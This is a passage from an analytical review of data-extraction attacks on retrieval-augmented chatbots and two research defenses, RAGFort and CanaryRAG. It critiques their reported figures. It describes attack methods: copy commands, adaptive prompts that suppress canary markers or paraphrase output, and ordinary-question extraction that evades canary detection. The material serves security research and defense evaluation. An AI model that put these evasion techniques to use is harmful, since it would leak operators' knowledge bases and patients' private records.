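These scores measure how much an answer conveys about the passages it is based on, so they don't measure how much of the rest of the store was extracted. IKEA had reached under 1% of the medical dialogues, so an accuracy of 0.93 is hard to explain unless the questions were about the passages it had reached.

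To rule out the possibility that the model already knew the facts, Wang and colleagues attacked stores of text newer than the training data of both the chatbot and the model writing the questions. Efficiency was 0.59 on BBC news articles, 0.56 on scientific papers and 0.52 on software documentation. The attack works on unfamiliar material too, although they did not repeat the comparison without retrieval on these stores.

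### A copy of the chatbot

*Silent Leaks* claims that an attacker can use the collected answers to build a rival chatbot. To test this on the Pokémon data, Wang and colleagues ran each attack for 512 queries, used the results as a new knowledge base, and asked the new system questions about 1,000 entries.

The substitute built from IKEA's answers got 43% of the multiple-choice questions right with the input defenses in place, and 41% with the output filter instead. Under the same defenses, the substitutes built from RAG-Thief and DGEA scored between 0% and 3%.

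The 2025 abstract calls the substitute's performance comparable to the original's, and the abstract of the conference version, *Silent Leaks* (2026), calls it close. The 2025 results don't support this, because they include no score for the original chatbot on the same test. The paper does report an accuracy of 0.94 for the original, but it comes from a different experiment and probably shouldn't be compared with the substitute's 0.43. The two experiments don't appear to use the same test, since a system with nothing stolen scored 0 in the substitute test and 0.17 in the earlier multiple-choice test.

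The experiments with the original system have a similar problem. The undefended medical chatbot scored 0.34 in the experiment that produced the 0.94 score, while a model with no documents scored 0.44 on medical questions in the earlier experiment. Accuracy figures from different parts of the paper therefore can't be compared.

A rival system that answers 43% of questions correctly, after 512 queries and with defenses running, is a partial copy. It could hurt a business whose customers mostly ask about popular entries, but it isn't evidence that the attacker has the whole encyclopedia.

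### Does this count as extraction?

Researchers disagree about what to call extraction through ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues consider a knowledge base compromised if the collected answers, however they are worded, let another model perform comparably to the original system. *Connect the Dots* similarly counts *implicit* attacks as theft. These attacks collect facts the system legitimately returns and rebuild the knowledge base from paraphrases and fragments.

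Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, disagree. They designed the CanaryRAG defense to prevent faithful reconstruction of a knowledge base, and argue that attackers who draw out information through harmless questions aren't attempting this. They also argue that a RAG system has to disclose some of the meaning of its documents to be useful, and that extracting facts through narrow questions is far too slow to rebuild a knowledge base.

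The published numbers don't settle the matter because each team tested something different.

| Study | Copy command in IKEA's queries | What counts as extracted | Result for IKEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | Every passage retrieved for an answered question | 56% to 88% of possible passages |
| Qi and colleagues | No | Word overlap between answers and retrieved passages | 0.2% (Chinese) and 2.0% (Vietnamese) |
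| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Passages with a ROUGE-L recall above 0.5 | 1.0% to 30.6% of possible passages |
| Xie and colleagues | Not tested | Passages with ROUGE-L above 0.5 and cosine similarity above 0.85 | – |

The measure in *Silent Leaks* overstates how much the attacker extracts. If the retriever returns four passages and the model uses a single fact from one of them, all four count as extracted.

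The overlap scores from Qi and colleagues, by contrast, understate extraction because they miss paraphrased facts. The scoring formula lowers IKEA's result further, though probably not by enough to explain the gap between it and the 27% that *Silent Leaks* reports. In the same benchmark, IKEA's answers were about as close in meaning to the passages with OpenAI's models as with small open models.

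Zhang and colleagues added a copy command to IKEA's questions, so their results are the least informative about ordinary questions. The low leakage shows that a copy command works poorly when combined with IKEA's questions.

Xie and colleagues left IKEA out of their tests because, they write, its output is markedly less faithful to the original in both wording and meaning than that of other attacks. They are right about wording. In the undefended medical test, IKEA's overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.53 for RAG-Thief and 0.96 for DGEA. But IKEA scored highest on meaning, at 0.71, compared with 0.65 for RAG-Thief and 0.57 for DGEA.

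DGEA's output copied the wording almost perfectly, yet it scored lower on similarity of meaning than IKEA's paraphrases, so this score can't show which attack is more faithful. Perhaps the embedding model processed only part of the long copied text, or the special format that DGEA requests lowered the score.

### When many answers become a leak

The disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular kind of store, because the harm works differently for patient records and for an encyclopedia.

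In the medical data, one published IKEA answer to a question about pelvic discomfort lists textbook causes such as endometriosis and urinary infections, along with details that read like a patient's own description, such as jelly-like dark bleeding. It names nobody and doesn't show which symptoms belonged to the same person. The system used four patients' conversations to produce the answer, and all four count toward the attack's efficiency, though probably none of the patients lost much privacy.

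By contrast, a single answer confirming the diagnosis of Dana, the invented bus driver, does serious harm. For patient records, the number of questions therefore matters much less than whether an answer links a private fact to an identifiable person. IKEA's broad questions are poorly suited to finding such links. An attacker who wanted them would ask narrower questions, and *Silent Leaks* doesn't test how often those succeed.

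Limits on bulk extraction therefore don't protect patients. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their defense doesn't guarantee the privacy of any single fact or record, and they advise against putting highly confidential material in a RAG system.

Suppose a company has bought or compiled an encyclopedia and sells access through a chatbot. In another published answer, the system explains how poison works in the Pokémon card game by listing one creature's attacks and the damage each does in different card sets. The chatbot is meant to answer such questions, and the company is harmed only when someone collects enough answers to serve customers without paying for the encyclopedia.

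A sensible test for this kind of store is what share of customers' questions the copy could answer and how many resources the attacker needed to make it. On the Pokémon data, the share was 43% after 512 queries. In a comparison of resource use on the same data, the attack used about 209,000 tokens of the attacker's own language model and took 87 minutes. Wang and colleagues contrast the low cost of extraction with the cost of building large knowledge bases, which they estimate at $5.1 million for DBpedia and $120 million for Cyc. The contrast exaggerates the threat, because those projects are vastly larger than an encyclopedia with 1,270 entries and would take far more queries to copy.

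The size of the knowledge base also explains much of the disagreement with Xie and colleagues. IKEA's broad questions reached almost half of a small knowledge base in 256 queries, but reconstructing the 112,000 medical dialogues this way would be slow.

Wang and colleagues call the result copyright infringement, which may be legally wrong. Copyright generally protects an encyclopedia's wording, not its facts, so a paraphrased copy might not infringe. Separately, European Union law gives database makers a right to prevent others from extracting a substantial part of a database's contents, and an operator can forbid bulk collection in its terms of service. Both concern the total amount taken, so a filter that looks at one answer at a time cannot enforce them.

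### Mixing in irrelevant passages

Wang and colleagues also looked for a defense against IKEA, their own attack. In one experiment on the medical data, differentially private retrieval lowered the attack's efficiency from 0.93 to 0.55 but retrieved fewer documents. They also designed a heuristic defense that replaces some of the retrieved passages with random ones from the 100 least relevant to the query. IKEA uses each answer to choose its next question, so irrelevant passages should make those choices worse.

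The table shows efficiency and the chatbot's multiple-choice accuracy at three replacement rates.

| Passages replaced | Pokémon efficiency | Pokémon accuracy | Medical efficiency | Medical accuracy | Harry Potter efficiency | Harry Potter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
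| 50% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the defense works but damages answers too much to be practical. On the Pokémon data, replacing one passage in ten cut efficiency from 0.61 to 0.13 and accuracy from 94% to zero.

That drop in accuracy is far larger than passage replacement should cause. If the system replaces each of four passages with a probability of 10%, all four remain in about 66% of cases ($0.9^4 \approx 0.656$). Even if the model failed every question where a passage was replaced, accuracy should still be around 62% (0.656 × 0.94). If the system instead always replaced one of the four, three relevant passages would remain, and the model should often find the answer in them. If the replacement happened before reranking, the reranker should have discarded most of the irrelevant passages.

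Other figures are also odd. The similarity between IKEA's answers and the retrieved Pokémon passages fell from 0.66 to 0.12, far below the 0.58 for a model with no documents. Efficiency rose when the system replaced half of the passages, perhaps because the measure counts the random passages as extracted too. A programming error or a step that the paper doesn't describe may have removed nearly all the relevant passages even at the 10% setting. The experiment needs repeating before anyone draws conclusions about a 10% replacement rate.

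If the defense worked as described, it would probably affect both attackers and legitimate users much less. Replacing a share $r$ of the passages would leave each query with only $(1-r)k$ relevant ones, so an attacker would need about $1/(1-r)$ times as many queries to collect the same number. That is 11% more queries if 10% of the passages are replaced, and twice as many if half are. In the second case, every legitimate user would also get answers based on half as many relevant passages.

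## Two purpose-built defenses, RAGFort and CanaryRAG

Most of the defenses above act at a single point in the system, and each can be bypassed. Two research systems from 2026 try to improve on them. RAGFort changes both retrieval and answer generation so that an attacker recovers less of the knowledge base. CanaryRAG plants random markers in the passages and stops the answer if a marker appears in it.

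### Within a topic and across topics

*RAGFort* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) describes two directions in which an extraction attack can expand. In within-topic extraction, which the paper calls *intra-class*, an attacker who has extracted one conversation about lithium can ask about doses, side effects and blood tests until little about lithium is left to extract. In across-topic (*inter-class*) extraction, the attacker can follow a mention of ibuprofen from psychiatry to pain medicine, and from there to sports injuries. RAG-Thief does both, because it builds new queries from the text it has already extracted.

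Limiting extraction across topics doesn't prevent extraction within a topic, and vice versa. A strict distance threshold keeps a question about lithium from retrieving passages on other topics, but the attacker can still copy every conversation about lithium. Summaries hide some of the detail in each conversation, but the attacker can still move on to other topics.

Li and colleagues argue that these two defenses also work poorly together. A threshold leaves the model with only a few passages, but a summary hides the details of each passage best when it blends several. This is plausible, but they don't test the combination.

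Instead, they simulated perfect protection by deleting up to 60% of a knowledge base. They removed whole topics, entries within each topic, or both, then built a new RAG system from what was left and measured its accuracy. Accuracy fell most when they removed both, which they take as evidence that a defense must limit extraction both across topics and within them.

The experiment may only show that deleting more entries does more damage. Removing 30% of the topics and then 30% of the entries in the remaining topics deletes 51% of the store (1 − 0.7²), and the paper doesn't report whether the combined version deleted the same total as the others.

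### How RAGFort separates topics

RAGFort's first module works against across-topic extraction. The operator runs it once, before the system goes live, in four steps:

1. An ordinary embedding model converts every passage into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups of vectors and gives each group a topic label. It works out the number of groups by itself.
3. The operator trains a new embedding model that moves passages with the same label closer together and passages with different labels further apart.
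4. The new vectors replace the old ones in the retriever's index.

The training in step 3 minimizes a supervised contrastive loss. For a passage $i$ in a training batch, the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_a)/\tau}}$$

where $z$ is an embedding, $P(i)$ is the set of other passages in the batch with the same label, $A(i)$ is the set of all other passages in the batch, sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

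Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the batch holds two other passages, one on the same topic with a similarity of 0.6 and one on a different topic with a similarity of 0.5. The fraction is $e^6/(e^6+e^5)$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002. A query about lithium should then retrieve mostly psychiatric conversations, leaving the attacker with fewer leads to other topics.

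This separation could also hurt legitimate users. For example, answering whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium may require passages on both pain medicine and psychiatry, and a retriever that keeps the two apart may miss half of the answer. The paper's accuracy test probably wouldn't reveal this problem, because its questions came from the stored items, so a single passage would usually be enough to answer each one.

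According to the paper, RAGFort gives the passages new embeddings but keeps the same query encoder, which leaves part of the design unclear. Distances between vectors from two differently trained models mean little unless the models still produce similar embeddings, so anyone rebuilding RAGFort would have to check the released code.

### Two models for one answer

The second module works against within-topic extraction while the system writes its answer. A *draft model* proposes a short run of tokens, and a *reference model*, usually a larger one, scores the same tokens. At each position, a rule decides whose prediction to use. The reference model takes over if

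$$\max_y q_t(y) \;<\; \max_y p_t(y) \;-\; \alpha\, D_{TV}(p_t, q_t) \;+\; \eta\, \frac{q_t(z)}{p_t(z)}$$

Here $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the draft and reference models give to each possible next token, so the two maxima measure how confident each model is. $D_{TV}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger difference makes a takeover less likely. The last term compares how likely each model is to generate the retrieved passage $z$, and makes a takeover more likely when the draft model is more likely to generate it. The operator sets the weights $\alpha$ and $\eta$.

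Suppose the draft model's confidence is 0.5, the reference model's is 0.6, $D_{TV}$ is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the draft model is twice as likely to copy the passage, the right-hand side is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is above 0.5, so the reference model takes over. If the draft model is only half as likely to copy it, the right-hand side is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the system keeps the draft model's token.

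The rule can therefore prevent copying only when the reference model would have written something else. If an attacker's command makes both models copy, both predict the passage's next word, and the copying continues whichever model the rule selects. Li and colleagues prove that their rule performs almost as well as the best possible one when both models predict text accurately. But this result concerns the rule's own objective and doesn't limit how much text can leak, so RAGFort is still a heuristic defense.

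### How much RAGFort protected

Li and colleagues used DGEA, which they call the Worm-attack, and RAG-Thief to attack stores of 2,500 medical conversations, 2,000 Enron emails and 320 math problems. They counted a passage as recovered if the output, compared with the passage, had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 and an embedding similarity above 0.85. The table shows the percentage of each store that the attacks recovered, averaged over three answering models (Qwen-14B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Gemma-3-27B).

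| Store and attack | No defense | Re-ranking | Summaries | Topic separation only | Two models only | RAGFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, DGEA | 16.6 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 9.1 |
| Medical, RAG-Thief | 56.2 | 54.4 | 45.7 | 42.3 | 48.4 | 28.0 |
| Email, DGEA | 30.9 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 22.9 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| Email, RAG-Thief | 51.5 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Math, DGEA | 46.6 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 29.1 |
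| Math, RAG-Thief | 69.1 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 38.1 |

Overall, RAGFort reduced recovery to 0.51 times its undefended level, compared with 0.87 for summaries and 0.91 for re-ranking. The paper's introduction says that RAGFort cuts recovery by more than half compared with earlier defenses, but recovery was about 41% lower than with summaries.

The two modules work better together. With topic separation alone, recovery was 0.75 of its undefended level, and with the pair of models alone it was 0.83. If the two effects were independent, combining them should reduce recovery to about 0.62 (0.75 × 0.83), but it fell to 0.51. This result is better evidence for protecting both directions than the deletion experiment.

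It is less clear why the second module works. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, the same model served as both draft and reference, so the reference couldn't have been more cautious than the draft. Yet on all three stores, the module alone reduced RAG-Thief's recovery by a larger proportion with this model than with either of the others. On the emails, for example, recovery fell from 47.9% to 27.9%. The module may work partly by making the wording less predictable, which would push some copies below the ROUGE-L cutoff without removing their facts. Li and colleagues didn't count recovered facts, so their results can't rule this out.

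Even with RAGFort in place, RAG-Thief recovered 28% of the medical store, or about 700 conversations. Li and colleagues ran the attacks as originally designed, so the results don't show what an attacker who knew about RAGFort could do.

#### Accuracy and computing cost

RAGFort had little effect on ordinary answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on the emails and fell by at most 1.6 points on the medical data. The paper's table shows a larger fall for Qwen-14B on the math problems, from 85.3% to 82.8%, although the paper describes every drop as below two points.

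The reported reductions in computation are harder to believe. On the medical data, computation per answer fell by about half with Qwen-14B and by 60% with Gemma-3-27B, which Li and colleagues attribute to the smaller draft model doing most of the generation. But in their published algorithm, the reference model scores every token the draft model proposes. Scoring several tokens at once saves time but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so total computation should rise unless the answers get shorter. Xie and colleagues later estimated that RAGFort needs 3.25 times the computation of an undefended system.

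### CanaryRAG and the idea of a canary

CanaryRAG borrows the *stack canary*, a defense from software security. A running program keeps temporary data in memory close to the address where it will continue when the current function ends. An attacker who sends more data than the program has reserved space for can overwrite this address and take control. To detect this, compilers place a known value, the canary, between the data and the address. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the canary too, and the program stops when it finds the change.

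A stack canary works because a correct program never overwrites it. Xie and colleagues, who posted CanaryRAG in April 2026 and presented it at the ACL conference that July, looked for something similar in a RAG system. They found that a model almost never repeats a random string of characters from a passage when it answers an ordinary question, because the string is irrelevant to the question, but it tends to copy the string when it copies the passage.

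CanaryRAG inserts random strings into the retrieved passages just before they reach the model. It doesn't change the stored documents, the retriever or the model, whereas RAGFort needs a newly trained embedding model and a rebuilt index for each knowledge base.

#### The target path

The *target path* is the normal run that answers the user, and no canary should appear in its output. The software checks each short stretch of the answer for canaries before releasing it. Each check also covers the previous stretch, so it can detect a canary split between the two.

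The position of the canaries affects how soon the defense detects an attack. A canary at the start of a sentence appears in the output before the model has copied the sentence, rather than after. In tests on the medical data, canaries at the start of sentences detected 94.1% of adaptive attacks, compared with 93.0% for those at the end of sentences and 88.4% for those between passages.

#### The oracle path

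An attacker who knows about the canaries can ask the model to leave them out or to disguise its output, so the target path alone isn't enough. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second model call in parallel, the *oracle path*, which wraps the user's message in an instruction to reproduce a marked passage. The canaries should appear in this second output, and the software raises an alarm if too many are missing. In most settings, Xie and colleagues allowed one missing canary.

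The user never sees the oracle's output. Its purpose is to reveal whether the user's message contains something that interferes with canaries.

| User's message | Canaries in the user's answer | Canaries in the oracle's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | No | Yes | The user gets the answer |
| Plain command to copy | Yes | Usually | The answer stops |
| Command to copy without the canaries | No | Too few | The answer stops |

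The oracle needs only one of the retrieved passages, and in the experiments it ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. This saves money, but a large answering model may follow a subtle instruction about the canaries that a small oracle model misses. The oracle would then print the canaries and raise no alarm. The answering models tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method works when the two models differ greatly in ability.

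### The comparison with other defenses

Xie and colleagues compared CanaryRAG with three other defenses on three small RAG systems, each storing 500 passages. They ran the *Pirates of the RAG* attack and RAG-Thief, with up to 1,500 attempts each, and gave the attacker ten on-topic questions to start with. They defined recovery as in the RAGFort paper.

The first two columns of results show the *Pirates of the RAG* attack on medical dialogues, with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. BERTScore measures how closely the words of ordinary answers match those of human reference answers in meaning, and higher is better. The last two columns are averages over both attacks and all three systems, relative to no defense.

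| Defense | Medical passages recovered (%) | Medical BERTScore | Average recovery | Average computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 0.517 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Re-ranking | 95.0 | 0.518 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Summaries | 76.0 | 0.485 | 0.67 | 4.80 |
| RAGFort | 50.2 | 0.493 | 0.60 | 3.25 |
| CanaryRAG | 1.6 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 1.90 |

CanaryRAG had by far the lowest recovery and barely affected answer quality. Its highest recovery was 8.8%, for RAG-Thief on a store of Wikipedia passages. These figures assume that the attacker can continue after every alarm, so an operator who suspends accounts should lose less.

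The CanaryRAG paper ran all the tests in this comparison, including those of competing defenses, as is normal in the field. Liu and colleagues found at least some concern about independent evaluation in 109 of the 118 defense papers they surveyed, mostly because researchers test their own defenses against attacks they set up themselves. The gap between 1.6% and 50.2% is too large for small differences in setup to explain, but the ranking of the other defenses is less certain.

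RAGFort did somewhat worse here than in its own paper (0.60 instead of 0.51), while summaries did much better (0.67 instead of 0.87). In three of the six tests, the attacker recovered less with summaries than with RAGFort. On the Wikipedia store, RAG-Thief recovered 10.4% with summaries and 37.0% with RAGFort. The two papers used different stores and models, and one of the attacks also differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but RAGFort doesn't reliably beat a simple summarizer.

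The BERTScores also lack a baseline, because Xie and colleagues don't give the score of a model without documents. A drop from 0.517 to 0.485 could therefore mean losing a small part of the benefit of retrieval or most of it. CanaryRAG's drop of 0.002 is reassuring in either case.

#### Delay and cost

Response times with CanaryRAG were close to those without it, because the oracle runs at the same time as the main answer. The second run still raised average computation to 1.9 times that of the undefended system. The paper describes CanaryRAG's effective overhead as the lowest of the defenses compared, although re-ranking added only 6%.

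CanaryRAG may also have to trade speed for safety. It can detect a canary in the user's answer immediately, but it can't confirm that canaries are missing from the oracle's output until the oracle has had time to produce them. If the system shows the user text in the meantime, an attacker who suppresses the canaries gets part of a passage before the alarm, but holding the text back delays answers for honest users too. The paper doesn't specify which approach the latency test used.

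### Attackers who know about the canaries

Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defense. One kind of attacker told the model to suppress the canaries, and another told it to transform the output, for example by encoding, translating or paraphrasing it. Both also postponed the extraction until after a harmless task, so that the oracle could complete its own task first. The table shows the percentage of attacks that CanaryRAG detected on the medical system.

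| Attack | Target path only | Both paths |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Suppressed canaries | 51.8 | 94.1 |
| Transformed output | 23.4 | 95.6 |

Without the oracle path, more than three quarters of the attacks with transformed output went undetected, compared with about one in 20 adaptive attacks when it was used.

Whether that remaining share matters depends on why those attacks succeeded. Suppose each query has an independent 94.1% chance of detection and the operator suspends an account after three alarms. An attacker would average 0.19 undetected queries per account (3 × 0.059 / 0.941), or about one for every five accounts. But if one wording reliably gets past both paths, the attacker can reuse it without raising further alarms. The paper reports only overall detection rates, so readers can't tell which case applies. It also tests adaptive attacks on only one of the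 three systems, and the attacks follow fixed strategies instead of searching for a wording that works.

### Counting alarms over a window of queries

CanaryRAG rarely raised an alarm for an ordinary question. The false-positive rate was 0.13% on the medical data, 0.08% on Wikipedia and 0.15% on a set of biomedical questions. Even such a low rate adds up for a frequent user, so Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after $k$ alarms within a window of $W$ queries. If false alarms are independent and each query has a probability $p$ of causing one, the chance of wrongly blocking an honest user is

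$$\Pr[X \ge k] = \sum_{i=k}^{W} \binom{W}{i} p^i (1-p)^{W-i}$$

At the medical rate of 0.13%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a window of 100 queries is $1 - 0.9987^{100}$, or about 12%, so blocking users after a single alarm would affect roughly one in eight of these heavy users. The chance of three or more false alarms is about 0.03%, or one in 3,100.

The threshold has to rise if real questions cause more false alarms than the test questions did. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, blocking users after three alarms would wrongly block about 8% of honest users over 100 queries. Waiting for six alarms would reduce this to about 0.05%. The higher threshold gives an attacker a few more attempts, but CanaryRAG still stops each answer in which it detects a leak.

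The false alarms may not be independent, as with other ways of counting flags per account. A tenant who asks to read three clauses of a lease could set off three alarms in a row. Xie and colleagues consider legitimate quotation mainly a matter for public documents, which need no protection, so CanaryRAG is a poor fit for a private store that users are allowed to quote.

### Paraphrases and ordinary questions

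A canary detects copying, so an answer that conveys the same facts in new words contains no canary. The oracle path can still catch an attacker who explicitly instructs the model to paraphrase, because that instruction may also disrupt the oracle's output. The test with transformed output included such instructions, but the paper reports no separate result for them.

In an outside test, Chen and colleagues also found that CanaryRAG gives partial protection. A plain copy command succeeded at most 9% of the time, but extraction using a model tampered with to paraphrase succeeded up to 23% of the time. Their own attack, which also used a tampered model, evaded CanaryRAG almost entirely.

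When asked an ordinary question, the model rewords the passages by default, without being told to. Nothing in the question makes the oracle leave out the canaries. Both paths behave as they should for an honest user, so CanaryRAG detects nothing if someone asks the medical chatbot whether Dana has bipolar disorder and it says yes.

Neither RAGFort nor CanaryRAG has a published result against an attack of this kind. Li and colleagues tested only against DGEA and RAG-Thief. Xie and colleagues left out IKEA because they don't regard it as an attempt to reconstruct the knowledge base.

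RAGFort might slow an ordinary-question attack somewhat, since its topic separation affects every query. If a broad question retrieves passages from fewer topics, each answer gives the attacker fewer ideas for the next question. But IKEA starts with a varied list of keywords from the whole field, so it can enter many topics directly instead of spreading from one to another. RAGFort's second module is unlikely to help, because if its draft and reference models both answer the question correctly, both reveal the fact.
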